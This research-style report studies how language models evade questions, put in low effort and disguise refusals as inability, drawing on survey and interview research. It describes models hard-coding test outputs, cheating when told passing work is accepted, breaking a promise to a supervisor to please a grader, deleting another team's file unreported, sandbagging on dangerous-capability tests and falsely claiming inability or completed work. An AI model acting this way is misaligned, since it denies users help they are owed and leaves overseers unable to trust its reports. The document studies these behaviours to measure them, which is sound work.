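The sociologist Steven Clayman examined more than 100 American and British news interviews to see how people get away with evading questions. His *Answers and evasions* (2001) distinguishes overt from covert resistance to a question. Interviewees who resist overtly let it show and then try to limit the damage, while those who resist covertly try to make it less noticeable. Only covert resistance is evasion as the term is used here, because someone who resists overtly admits to leaving the question unanswered.

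Clayman uses the word "evasive" more sparingly, for responses that the people in the interview treat as inadequate. The word implies misconduct, and an interviewee may think that sidestepping a bad question was fair. This concern is reasonable, and it applies to the model that won't say how it would vote. But Clayman's criterion would work poorly for coding model responses, because a user who doesn't notice an evasion won't treat it as inadequate.

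Evasion is hard to detect partly because answers have no grammatical marker, whereas questions usually do. People use other signals to show that they are answering, such as repeating words from the question. One of Clayman's interviewees, asked about the side effects of a cancer treatment, began, "The side effects could be quite severe". A language model can repeat the question's words whether or not it goes on to answer, so a coder should give this signal little weight.

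The opening of a response is also a poor guide to whether it will answer the question. One British politician, asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits, spent three sentences attacking the existing system before describing those attractions. The interviewer let him finish, and he did answer. Pat Buchanan, President Reagan's communications director, was interrupted. Asked how officials came to be leaking stories against him, he began with leaks in Reagan's first term, and the interviewer cut in to point out that he hadn't been there then. Interviewers have to judge these detours as they happen, Clayman notes, but someone coding a model's response can read to the end first.

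In *Slippery politicians*, the psychologist Peter Bull reports how often British party leaders answered questions in 33 televised interviews. A response counted as a reply only if it gave the information requested, and as a non-reply if it gave none of it. Intermediate cases included incomplete replies and answers by implication. On average the leaders replied to 46% of questions. Thomas and colleagues cite reply rates of 39% to 46% from Bull's work, compared with 70% to 89% for people who weren't politicians.

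Bull and Kate Mayer published a list of ways of not replying in 1993, and the later version that Bull presents in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* has 43 entries. The list shows how much of this behavior is covert. Bull and Strawson's *Can't answer?* applies such typologies to Theresa May's exchanges with the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn in 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions. She replied to 11% of his questions. Her typical methods were to ignore the question, change it into a different one, or state or imply that she had already answered. The last method stretches the definition of evasion, because someone who falsely states that they have answered is lying about the response itself. In a model, this would be disguised noncompliance.

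### Nine categories for a political answer

A list of 43 techniques is too long for most coding projects. In 2026, SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language-analysis tasks, used a shorter scheme by Thomas and colleagues. The scheme sorts answers into three levels of clarity and nine categories. The data are questions put to four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Questions with several parts were split so that each part has its own label.

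The table applies the scheme to an invented question, "Which common painkillers should my father avoid with his blood thinner?" *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) tested how well Grok-4-Fast, a 2025 model, recognized each category in real interviews, and the last column gives its F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

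| Clarity level | Category | Invented reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin." | 0.73 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Paracetamol is the only one I'd keep in the house." | 0.31 |
| Ambivalent | General | "Some painkillers make bleeding more likely." | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Ibuprofen is one." | 0.13 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "With blood thinners, what matters most is taking them on time." | 0.31 |
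| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Looking after a parent is hard, and you're doing well." | 0.30 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I don't advise on individual medicines." | 0.72 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know which ones interact with it." | 0.82 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which blood thinner does he take?" | 1.00 |

Dodging belongs in the middle level, even though the dodging reply contains nothing the daughter asked for, because in a "clear non-reply" the speaker has to be open about not answering. The three levels measure how plainly people can see whether they got an answer, which is close to what matters for evasion but not exactly the same. An implicit reply conveys the information to a listener who can work it out, and a partial reply is honest if the speaker says it is partial, so general, deflecting and dodging replies are the best candidates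 for evasion.

Trained annotators agree almost perfectly when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, but less when a reply is ambivalent. Thomas and colleagues compared three annotators' labels for 317 question-and-answer pairs using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.97 for distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, 0.71 for ambivalent from clear replies, and 0.65 for ambivalent replies from clear non-replies. Agreement was lowest, at 0.43, for distinguishing general from implicit replies. Confusing these two matters because an implicit reply contains an answer, while a general one may not.

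The same pattern appears in Romanian. In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) applied the same scheme to 3,574 exchanges with five Romanian presidents. Annotators agreed much more closely on what speakers had stated than on what they had left unstated. Agreement was complete for requests for clarification (kappa of 1.00) and high for claims of ignorance (0.88), but poor for general replies (0.46) and deflections (0.36).

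Models often miss evasion too. Grok-4-Fast found fewer than one in five of the dodging replies and labeled 42% of the implicit replies as explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that the model often treated a reply as a direct answer because it stayed on topic. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system's main problem was confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones, and that human annotators disagree over the same distinction. Newer models do better. In Ștefan and Nisioi's tests, GPT-5.4 reached an average F1 of 0.63 across the nine categories in English and 0.67 in Romanian.

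In the competition, the best system scored 0.89 on the three levels and 0.68 on the nine categories. These scores are somewhat generous, because a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's. The winning team's system did well on the three levels by first classifying each answer into one of the nine categories and then looking up the corresponding level. Several other leading teams did the same. Identifying how a speaker handled the question seems easier than judging how clear the answer was.

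More categories don't always help, though. Ma and colleagues graded executives' answers to questions about company results on earnings calls. Their pilot used five grades of evasiveness, and agreement stayed below a kappa of 0.5. When they used three grades, two people who labeled 100 answers reached a kappa of 0.835, and 10 of their 11 disagreements involved the middle grade. A coder can see whether a speaker "asked a question back" but has to judge where "slightly evasive" ends and "moderately evasive" begins.

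Ma and colleagues also show how hedging misleads a classifier. They trained a small model to grade the answers, and in just over half of its errors it marked a direct answer as partly evasive. One executive, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied, "We do expect it to occur soon". The reply means yes, but the words "expect" and "soon" apparently led the classifier to mark it as partly evasive. The classifier also made the opposite error, often grading an answer as direct when an analyst had asked for a number and the executive listed specific actions instead. A coder who looks for vague wording would make both mistakes, so coders need to check whether a reply answers the question before they consider its tone.

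Another problem is that their top grade covers both off-topic answers and explicit refusals, so an executive who says the company doesn't publish a figure counts as "fully evasive". That distinction is the most important one for judging a model's honesty, though an investor may not care about it.

### Evasion in model responses

*Blind Refusal* combines the two in a similar way. It tested how 18 model configurations handled 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most cases the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, or deserved an exception. Another model judged whether each response helped, flatly refused or "deflected", the paper's term for a substantial response that doesn't help.

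Models helped with 24.6% of the requests to get around such rules. The other 75.4% of responses include both flat refusals and deflections, so that figure is only an upper limit on the rate of evasion. The rate of helping ranged from 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58.0% for Grok-4, but Grok-4 also helped with a third of the requests to get around good rules.

Deflection is a much broader category than evasion. A response that says "I can't help you disable the tracker" and then offers to draft a letter to a civil liberties group would count as a deflection, even though it openly declines. The paper reproduces seven exchanges in which models withheld help, and in all seven the model states that it can't or won't do what the user asked. (Whether "can't" was true is a question about disguised noncompliance.) However, one of the examples written to instruct the judge is an evasion. A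 user wants to get around a regulation imposed retroactively. The response offers sympathy, then suggests a lawyer, an industry association and a careful record of dates, but never mentions that it has left out what the user asked for.

Seven selected examples can't show how common each type is. Researchers could find out by also coding each deflection for whether it states that it is leaving out what the user asked for. They would probably find fewer evasions than in everyday use, because the requests were worded to push the model into either helping or explicitly refusing.

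Of the responses that withheld help, 56.5% discussed the specific reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience. A model can engage with a user's situation in detail without doing what the user asked, so engagement is weak evidence of an answer. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the judge on the three types of response, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. People and models consistently answer the question "Could the user do it after reading this?", at least when the request is for practical help. This test works less well for the rent control questions, because they leave the user with nothing to do afterwards.

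On political topics, a model can also evade by leaving out a fact, and readers may not notice the omission. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025) used the six official UN languages to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. It distinguishes hard censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from soft censorship, in which a response omits or plays down key facts. The study found censorship across the board, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's home country. The censorship was usually either hard or soft, and rarely both at once.

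Soft censorship fits the definition of evasion when the user asked for the missing facts or for a full account. But any short biography leaves out most of a person's life, so one omission proves little. A pattern of omissions is better evidence. For example, if a model mentions a politician's corruption trial in French but leaves it out in the language of the politician's own country, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

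Developers have started to measure how their models handle political questions, but mainly to detect bias. OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, scores responses for several faults, including one-sided coverage and refusals to engage. Anthropic's, published the following month, gives a model pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political positions and compares the responses to each pair. It also records refusals and whether a response acknowledges opposing views.

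Comparing responses to the two sides works well for catching a model that writes a confident essay for one party and a hedged one for the other, but less well for catching a model that is equally vague to both. Acknowledging opposing views is not by itself evidence for or against evasion. It improves an overview of the rent control debate, but a user who asked about the number of homes may get it instead of an answer. To measure evasion, developers would have to check whether each response answers its own question, as well as compare it with its counterpart.

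### What the user cannot see

Clayman's interviewees take a risk when they sidestep a question. The interviewer may repeat it or object on air, as one did when US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin answered a question about gasoline taxes with a cheerful account of the economy. Reporters may also make the evasion itself a news story. The interviewer is a professional who often has a good idea of what a full answer would contain.

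A chatbot user often has no such idea, which is why they are asking. The daughter who reads "I don't advise on individual medicines" will call a pharmacist, but if she reads three fluent paragraphs about painkillers, she may conclude there was nothing more to know. The study by Zheng and colleagues suggests she might even rate the vague response about as transparent as the refusal.

A developer can also miss evasions by tracking refusals through phrases such as "I can't help with that". A model can then lower its measured refusal rate by dropping the phrase while withholding just as much. The developer would record an improvement, but users would be worse off because they would no longer know that anything was missing.

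Evasion is a more serious problem when the question is about the model's own conduct. A developer might ask a model whether it skipped any tests while fixing a program, and the model might accurately describe how it approaches testing without saying whether it skipped any. An open refusal would have prompted the developer to check the logs, but this reply gives them no reason to.

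## Low effort: answers that are only good enough to pass

A model that checks six of the 28 pairs of medicines, reports the three interactions it finds and stops may be making too little effort rather than objecting to the request or hiding something. Survey researchers have studied the same kind of low effort in people since the 1980s, and much of what they have learned is about how hard it is to recognize.

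### Why respondents settle for less

Herbert Simon wrote about satisficing, or settling for good enough, in the 1950s, and Krosnick based a theory of survey answers on the idea in 1991. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, describe a weak and a strong form. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps of answering, but carelessly, and give the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment. They look to the wording of the question for an answer that is easy to defend, and if they find none, they choose arbitrarily.

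Suppose an interviewer asks people how often they saw a doctor in the past year. A careful respondent works back through the months and counts seven visits. A weak satisficer remembers two in the spring and one last week, and says three. A strong satisficer says "once or twice" because that sounds normal.

In Krosnick's theory, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. An interviewer who reads the questions too fast makes the task harder. Respondents are more able if they have often thought about the topic. They are more motivated if they care about it, expect the survey to be useful and aren't yet tired. They are less motivated if the interviewer behaves as though a rough answer will do.

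Researchers can't observe a skipped step, so they look for signs of it in the answers. The table lists the usual signs, each with an explanation other than low effort. All except rounded numbers appear in Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*.

| Supposed sign | As a shortcut | As a careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | Saves the work of forming an answer | The person searched and found nothing |
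| The same rating for every item on a list | One decision serves for all the items | The person sees no difference between them |
| Agreeing with every statement | Agreeing is easier than thinking of objections | The person holds all of those views |
| Choosing the first or last option | The person takes whatever will do | That option fits best |
| Reporting too few events | The person stops searching memory early | The person has forgotten some |
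| A rounded number | A guess replaces a count | The person knows the figure only roughly |

Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether someone was satisficing, so they used identical ratings as a stand-in. In the 1980 General Social Survey, interviewers asked a third of 1,468 American adults how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts. Parents did not vary their ratings more than people without children, although they should have been more motivated.

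Krosnick and Alwin then removed the people whose ratings varied least. In the full sample, people who valued independence in children were only slightly less likely to value conformity, with a correlation of −0.12. As they removed more people who rated the qualities similarly, the correlation reached −0.47, much closer to the results of earlier studies in which people had to rank the qualities. Krosnick and Alwin concluded that satisficing had obscured the real pattern. But ranking forces people to put some qualities below others, and removing everyone who rates them alike has much the same effect. The correlation would probably have become more negative even if all the people removed had sincerely valued both independence and conformity.

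They also describe a case in which nobody can tell whether the shortcut was giving an opinion or choosing "no opinion". Schuman and Presser had asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related when the survey didn't offer a no-opinion option, but unrelated among people who still gave opinions when it did. Perhaps people without an opinion had been giving the same easy answer to both questions, or perhaps the option let people with real opinions avoid the work of reporting them.

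### Careful answers that look careless

Turner, Sturgis and Martin (2015), in *Empirical indicators of survey satisfying*, found that "don't know" answers and rounded numbers took significantly longer, on average, than other answers. If people gave these answers to save effort, the answers should have come quickly.

Someone who says "I don't know" after a long pause has probably searched for an answer, and someone who says "about 30" may have tried to count. But response time isn't a precise measure of effort either. A person may spend the pause deciding whether to admit ignorance, or may stop searching after ten seconds when twenty would have been enough. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give these answers mainly to finish quickly.

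Survey researchers call giving identical ratings "straightlining", and many remove respondents who do it from their data. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, argue that this can remove good data. A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. Reuning and Plutzer call straightlining valid when someone reads the questions carefully, answers truthfully and still gives the same answer throughout.

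To estimate how common this is, they simulated people answering five questions about satisfaction with life. Each simulated person *i* forms a private answer to question *j*:

*X*\*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *λ*<sub>*j*</sub>*η*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *η* is the person's true satisfaction, *λ* is how strongly the question reflects it, and *ε* is random error. The person then ticks whichever of six boxes the private answer falls in. A better question has a higher *λ* or a smaller error. As the errors shrink, one person's five private answers move closer together, so they fall in the same box more often.

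All 1,000 people in each simulation answered carefully, and 7.3% of them straightlined at the baseline settings. The figure rose to 11.4% with less random error, to 11.0% with questions that better reflected true satisfaction, and to 16.3% with both improvements. In the real survey behind the simulation, the 2006 wave of an American study of health and retirement, 16.4% straightlined. Reuning and Plutzer note how close this is to 16.3% and warn that a researcher who deletes straightliners might be deleting mostly careful people. But they had chosen the baseline settings to resemble the real survey, so 7.3% is the fairer comparison. By that figure, careful people would account for less than half of the real straightlining.

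Deleting them would still do damage. In the simulations, it made the estimated effect of discrimination on life satisfaction 13% to 24% too small.

A simple remedy for questions like these is to reverse the wording of one of them. When Reuning and Plutzer did this, the share of careful people who straightlined fell from 7.28% to 0.14%, because someone who strongly agrees that life is going well has to disagree that it is going badly.

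Reversing one question makes it much easier to spot careless respondents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are careless and that half of those tick the same box all the way down. If all the questions point the same way, about 66 of the 900 careful people will also straightline, outnumbering the 50 careless ones, so straightlining is weak evidence of carelessness. With one question reversed, the same 50 careless people will straightline but only about one careful person will, so the evidence is nearly conclusive.

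How well a sign indicates low effort depends on how often careful respondents also show it, which varies from task to task. Counting the sign therefore doesn't measure low effort. A researcher who counts short or incomplete model responses and calls the total "laziness" makes the same mistake as the survey analysts who deleted straightliners.

### What effort means for a model

People save effort because thinking is tiring and they have other things to do. Researchers don't need to assume anything similar about a language model, but they then have to define "effort" as something they can count. The main candidates are the computation the model uses, the task steps it carries out, and the sources it opens.

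A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it puts more computation into an answer mainly by producing more tokens. Reasoning models produce many tokens working through intermediate steps before they answer. Some let the developer or user set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, so a brief check of the medicines may reflect a setting that someone chose to save money. It is also hard to interpret the length of the reasoning without knowing how difficult the task was. A few lines may be enough for one question about ibuprofen but are unlikely to cover 28 pairs of medicines.

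More computation doesn't reliably produce more complete work. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and scored how closely each model kept to them, out of 100. They tested several models with and without extended reasoning. When the instruction gave an exact length, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 55.4 to 61.3, lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0, and barely changed Qwen3-32B's.

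Counting steps and sources comes closer to measuring low effort as this report defines it, because the definition concerns the work that a full answer needs. If the daughter asks the model to check each pair of drugs in a database, the log will record how many pairs the model looked up. But a model can open a page and ignore it, so the count shows only that the model could have used the page.

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) applies satisficing theory directly to language models. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 labeled 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Li then shuffled the answer options, or asked which options were *not* the main contribution, much as a survey designer reverses a question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models changed fewer. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that agreed with the experts were unreliable by these checks.

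These checks show that some correct labels rested on superficial cues. They don't show that the model held back effort, because Li limited each response to a single token, which left the model no way to work longer on a hard paper than on an easy one. "New finding" was also the right label for 79% of the papers, so a model could score well by favoring it without reading closely. The result resembles strong satisficing, but the cause may be different.

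### Work that stops early

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". It returned programs with comments such as "add the rest here" in place of the code they had asked for. In January 2024, OpenAI released an update meant to reduce the problem. Researchers have continued to study unfinished work in later models.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model on requests with several parts or a set length. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word analysis. It wrote 988 when it was also told to be as detailed as possible and run with a setting that made its output more varied. DeepSeek's model went from 130 words to 712. GPT-4o also left out two of the five physics topics it was asked to cover and gave five items when asked for at least eight.

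The 988-word response is the most useful result because it shows that GPT-4o could write at that length, so inability can't explain why its first response was only 326 words. But the first response might reflect training that favors brevity rather than a tendency to skip work, and the experiment was small, with older models and only a few prompts. The scoring also shows how easily an omission can be missed. An automated measure that checked for expected concepts gave the five-item list 0.90 out of 1.

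Longer lists have another problem that doesn't depend on effort. Harada and colleagues, cited by Ma and Liu, found that a model's chance of following every instruction in a prompt falls roughly exponentially as the number of instructions grows. If a model handled each pair of medicines correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 28 pairs right only 24% of the time. A slightly unreliable model can therefore be expected to answer long requests incompletely, even if it never skips anything on purpose.

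Zhang and colleagues found that most models followed length instructions reasonably well for short responses but did much worse for long ones. One cause was a limit on ability, because models couldn't tell how many words they had written. Other models seemed to fall short because of what the researchers call lazy strategies, such as falsely claiming that they can't follow the instruction. In this report's terms, such a claim is disguised noncompliance, even if it saves effort.

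A model can also cut a list short because someone trained it to. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a model trained to stop partway through lists of 8 to 14 items. The daughter's eight medicines would fall within that range, and the answer she got would look like ordinary low effort.

### How a grader can reward work that merely passes

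During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model, and it rarely checks everything. Suppose a grader for the medicines task checks only whether the response names the three most dangerous interactions. A response that covers all 28 pairs gets the same score as one that stops after those three, so training doesn't favor the complete response. If training also penalizes length, it favors the shorter one.

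This can happen even if the model has no notion of a grader, because training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a more troubling possibility, that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

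A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, so observing behavior alone can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed, by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behavior and the developer preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If each copy does what the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is reward-seeking.

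They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could then complete its coding task by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
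|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership and the grader wanted opposite things. The late version mostly sided with the grader, even when that meant breaking a promise. The grader's influence also grew over training for harmless coding style choices, on average across 14 tests, though the trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main tests. These unreleased versions don't show how the finished o3 behaved, but the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its grader.

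Reward-seeking differs from low effort. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may work very hard to make tests pass if it believes its reward depends on them. In Krosnick's terms, such a model is highly motivated, but only for work that affects its reward. Its effort would fall short in work that the grader doesn't check, so a developer who looked only at the graded work would see a diligent model.

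Telling models what work will be accepted can have a similar effect without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, fewer agents cheated, but 34% still did. Interviewers who seem content with rough answers encourage satisficing in people, and an accepted cheat seems to affect agents in much the same way, but far more strongly.

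### Cheating on tasks

Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance.

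These rates don't measure low effort, though the two overlap. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent completed the task but harmed the other team. By contrast, an agent that reads three of ten documents and writes a thin but truthful summary has done too little work without cheating. The two overlap when an agent fakes a result instead of producing it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a common example, in which agents asked to write a program hard-code the outputs needed to pass the automated tests.

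### Where a shortcut becomes disguised noncompliance

Suppose the model has checked six pairs of medicines and found three interactions. It could describe this in several ways:

- "I've checked six of the 28 pairs, and these three interact." This is low effort, honestly reported.
- "These three interact." This is still low effort. The daughter may assume that the list is complete, but the model hasn't said so.
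- "I checked all 28 pairs, and only these three interact." If the model had the information that it stopped at six, this is disguised noncompliance, because it gives a false impression of having done the work.

Saving effort may be the original reason in all three cases. The last one belongs in a different category because the model gives a false account of its work, and that would be true even if the model had no objection to the request. An agent can also misrepresent its work without stating anything false. For example, it can write a program that returns the expected answer for each known test, and nothing useful for any other input, so that it looks finished.

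The condition about what the model knew matters because some false reports are mistakes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a programming task in which agents often wrongly assumed that they had been given the answers. An agent that openly uses those answers because of this assumption has misunderstood the task. The UK's AI Security Institute allows for such mistakes by defining cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

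For partial refusals, it helps to record how much of the work the model skipped separately from what it led the user to believe about it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* makes a similar distinction for cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task, and what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both.

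Asking the model afterwards won't always settle the matter. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models took forbidden shortcuts in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, and that when asked about them later, they called them wrong less than half the time. These answers weren't necessarily lies, since a model can describe a shortcut accurately without judging it to be wrong. A developer who asks only "Did you cheat?" may therefore get a sincere but useless "no". "Which files did you open?" is a better question because the developer can check the answer against the logs.

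### Unfinished work that looks like a result

Low effort matters for alignment even when the model is honest and willing, because developers increasingly rely on models to check other models. Suppose a developer asks a model to review 40 files for security flaws. The model reads the first ten, finds nothing and replies, "I found no flaws." The reply is true, but the developer may release the software because of it.

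Straightlining can also happen when a model grades other models' responses. If it rates 200 responses in a row "acceptable", they may all be acceptable, or it may have stopped distinguishing between them. As in a survey, the ratings alone don't show which. To find out, the developer could mix in a few clearly unacceptable responses, which would serve the same purpose as a reversed question.

Low effort can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that gives up early on a test of dangerous skills gets a low score, and the developer may conclude that it lacks those skills. A user who gives the same model more time, or tells it to keep going, could get a much better result than the developer expected.

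These errors may not average out over many tasks. If models, like survey respondents, cut corners most when the work is hard, they will leave out the longest files and the least obvious drug interactions, where a reviewer is also most likely to have missed something.

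## Disguised noncompliance: "won't" presented as "can't" or as best effort

A model that checks six pairs of medicines and reports having checked all 28 misrepresents its effort. A model can also misrepresent its ability by saying it can't do something its developer trained it to avoid. Either way, the user doesn't find out that more help was available. For example, a user who reads that nobody could grade drug interactions from a list of medicines may not bother asking a pharmacist.

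People often say "can't" when they mean "won't", sometimes out of kindness. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), a blog post about early Claude models, opens with a parent who decides a toddler has had enough raisins and says there are none left, which leaves the toddler with nothing to argue against.

A response is disguised noncompliance if it withholds help and creates a false impression. The definition leaves out motive because a model's motives, if it has any, are hard to establish.

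### Three ways to arrive at a false "I can't"

Suppose the daughter photographs the labels on her father's medicine bottles and asks the model to type out the doses. It replies, "I can't read images," although it can.

The model may be wrong about what it can do, perhaps because it learned from text about earlier models that couldn't read images. If so, it would give the same reply to a photo of a cat. The daughter gets a false impression, but the model isn't withholding anything, just as a survey respondent isn't withholding anything when he says "don't know" because he has forgotten the payslip in his drawer. This isn't disguised noncompliance, and a line in the model's instructions about what it can do may be enough to correct the mistake.

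Or training may have taught the model to say "I can't read images" in response to anything medical, perhaps because the people who rated its responses preferred that sentence to a refusal that sounded preachy. Such a model would still transcribe a restaurant menu. Its denial does count as disguised noncompliance, because it depends on the topic and not on what the model can do. This can happen without the model or the developer intending to mislead the daughter.

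Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, calls this pattern "learned incapacity". In one 86-turn conversation, a model analyzed outside companies and even fictional ones. When asked about its own provider, it replied that the function wasn't available or that it couldn't judge without internal documents. It presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, which makes the second excuse hard to believe. Lee makes no claim about intentions or internal mechanisms, and one conversation can't show how common the pattern is.

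Finally, the model may have accurate information about its ability but deny having that ability to avoid the task. This is the clearest case of disguised noncompliance. It is also the most worrying, because such a model could deny other abilities whenever that suited its aims, including on topics where nobody had trained it to deny them.

The daughter would read the same sentence in each case. A developer can identify a model that is mistaken about its ability to read images by changing the subject of the photo, since that error shouldn't depend on what the image shows. It is much harder to tell a trained denial from a knowing one. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that a deceiver must both mislead someone with false information and privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts. A transcript doesn't show that private representation.

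When asked why it refused, a model gives an explanation shaped by the same training as the refusal, and the explanation may be no more accurate. Written reasoning is better evidence when it includes a plan, but it is incomplete. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a hint often changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time.

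### Saying "no" to avoid the next question

Survey researchers can't see motives either, but they have shown that some respondents give false answers to save themselves trouble. The evidence comes from filter questions, which determine whether a respondent gets further questions on a topic. Someone who says yes to "Have you bought a coat this year?" may then have to say when and where they bought it and for how much, while someone who says no skips those questions.

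Surveys ask these questions in one of two orders. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each "yes". In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions before any follow-ups. Only people in the interleafed format can learn, while they are still answering filter questions, that "no" shortens the interview.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested whether people take advantage of this. They drew a sample of 12,400 adults from German labor market records and interviewed about 19% of them by telephone between August and October 2011. The comparison of the two formats uses 1,200 of these people, who were randomly assigned to one format or the other. Each person got 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, past jobs and sources of income, and every "yes" led to four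 follow-ups.

*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) compared the German results with three other data sets. The table shows the percentage of filter questions to which people answered yes.

| Survey | Type of interview | Respondents | Interleafed | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011 | Telephone | 1,200 | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Netherlands, April 2012 | Online | 3,767 | 36.6% | 42.9% |
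| Netherlands, May 2012 | Online | 3,601 | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| United States, 2013 | In person | 304 | 46.2% | 49.5% |

The interleafed format reduced the number of "yes" answers by about one per person in Germany and the Netherlands. In the United States, the reduction was about half a "yes" per person and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.066). Bach and colleagues suggest that people may be more honest when an interviewer is in the room.

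A lower rate of "yes" doesn't prove that the additional "no" answers are false. People in the grouped format might say yes too often out of habit, which researchers call acquiescence. Eckman and colleagues checked the German answers against linked administrative records and found strong support for underreporting in the interleafed format and less for acquiescence. They describe this as the first clear evidence that grouping makes answers to filter questions more accurate, but add that the underreporting doesn't always occur.

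An earlier experiment had more mixed results. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found that the gap between formats grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both results fit the idea that people learn to save effort. But where answers could be checked, those from the grouped format were no more accurate than those from the interleafed format.

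Kreuter and colleagues also found more missing answers to the follow-ups in the grouped format, where these come later. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018), based on interviews by US Census Bureau staff, suggests why. People in the grouped format struggled to recall details of purchases they had mentioned earlier. Some couldn't remember having said yes, and others described the wrong item. Ten of the 15 people who tried both formats strongly preferred to get the follow-ups immediately after each filter question. The study was small and couldn't check anyone's answers, but it suggests that grouping, which prevents false "no" answers, may produce more genuine "don't know" answers.

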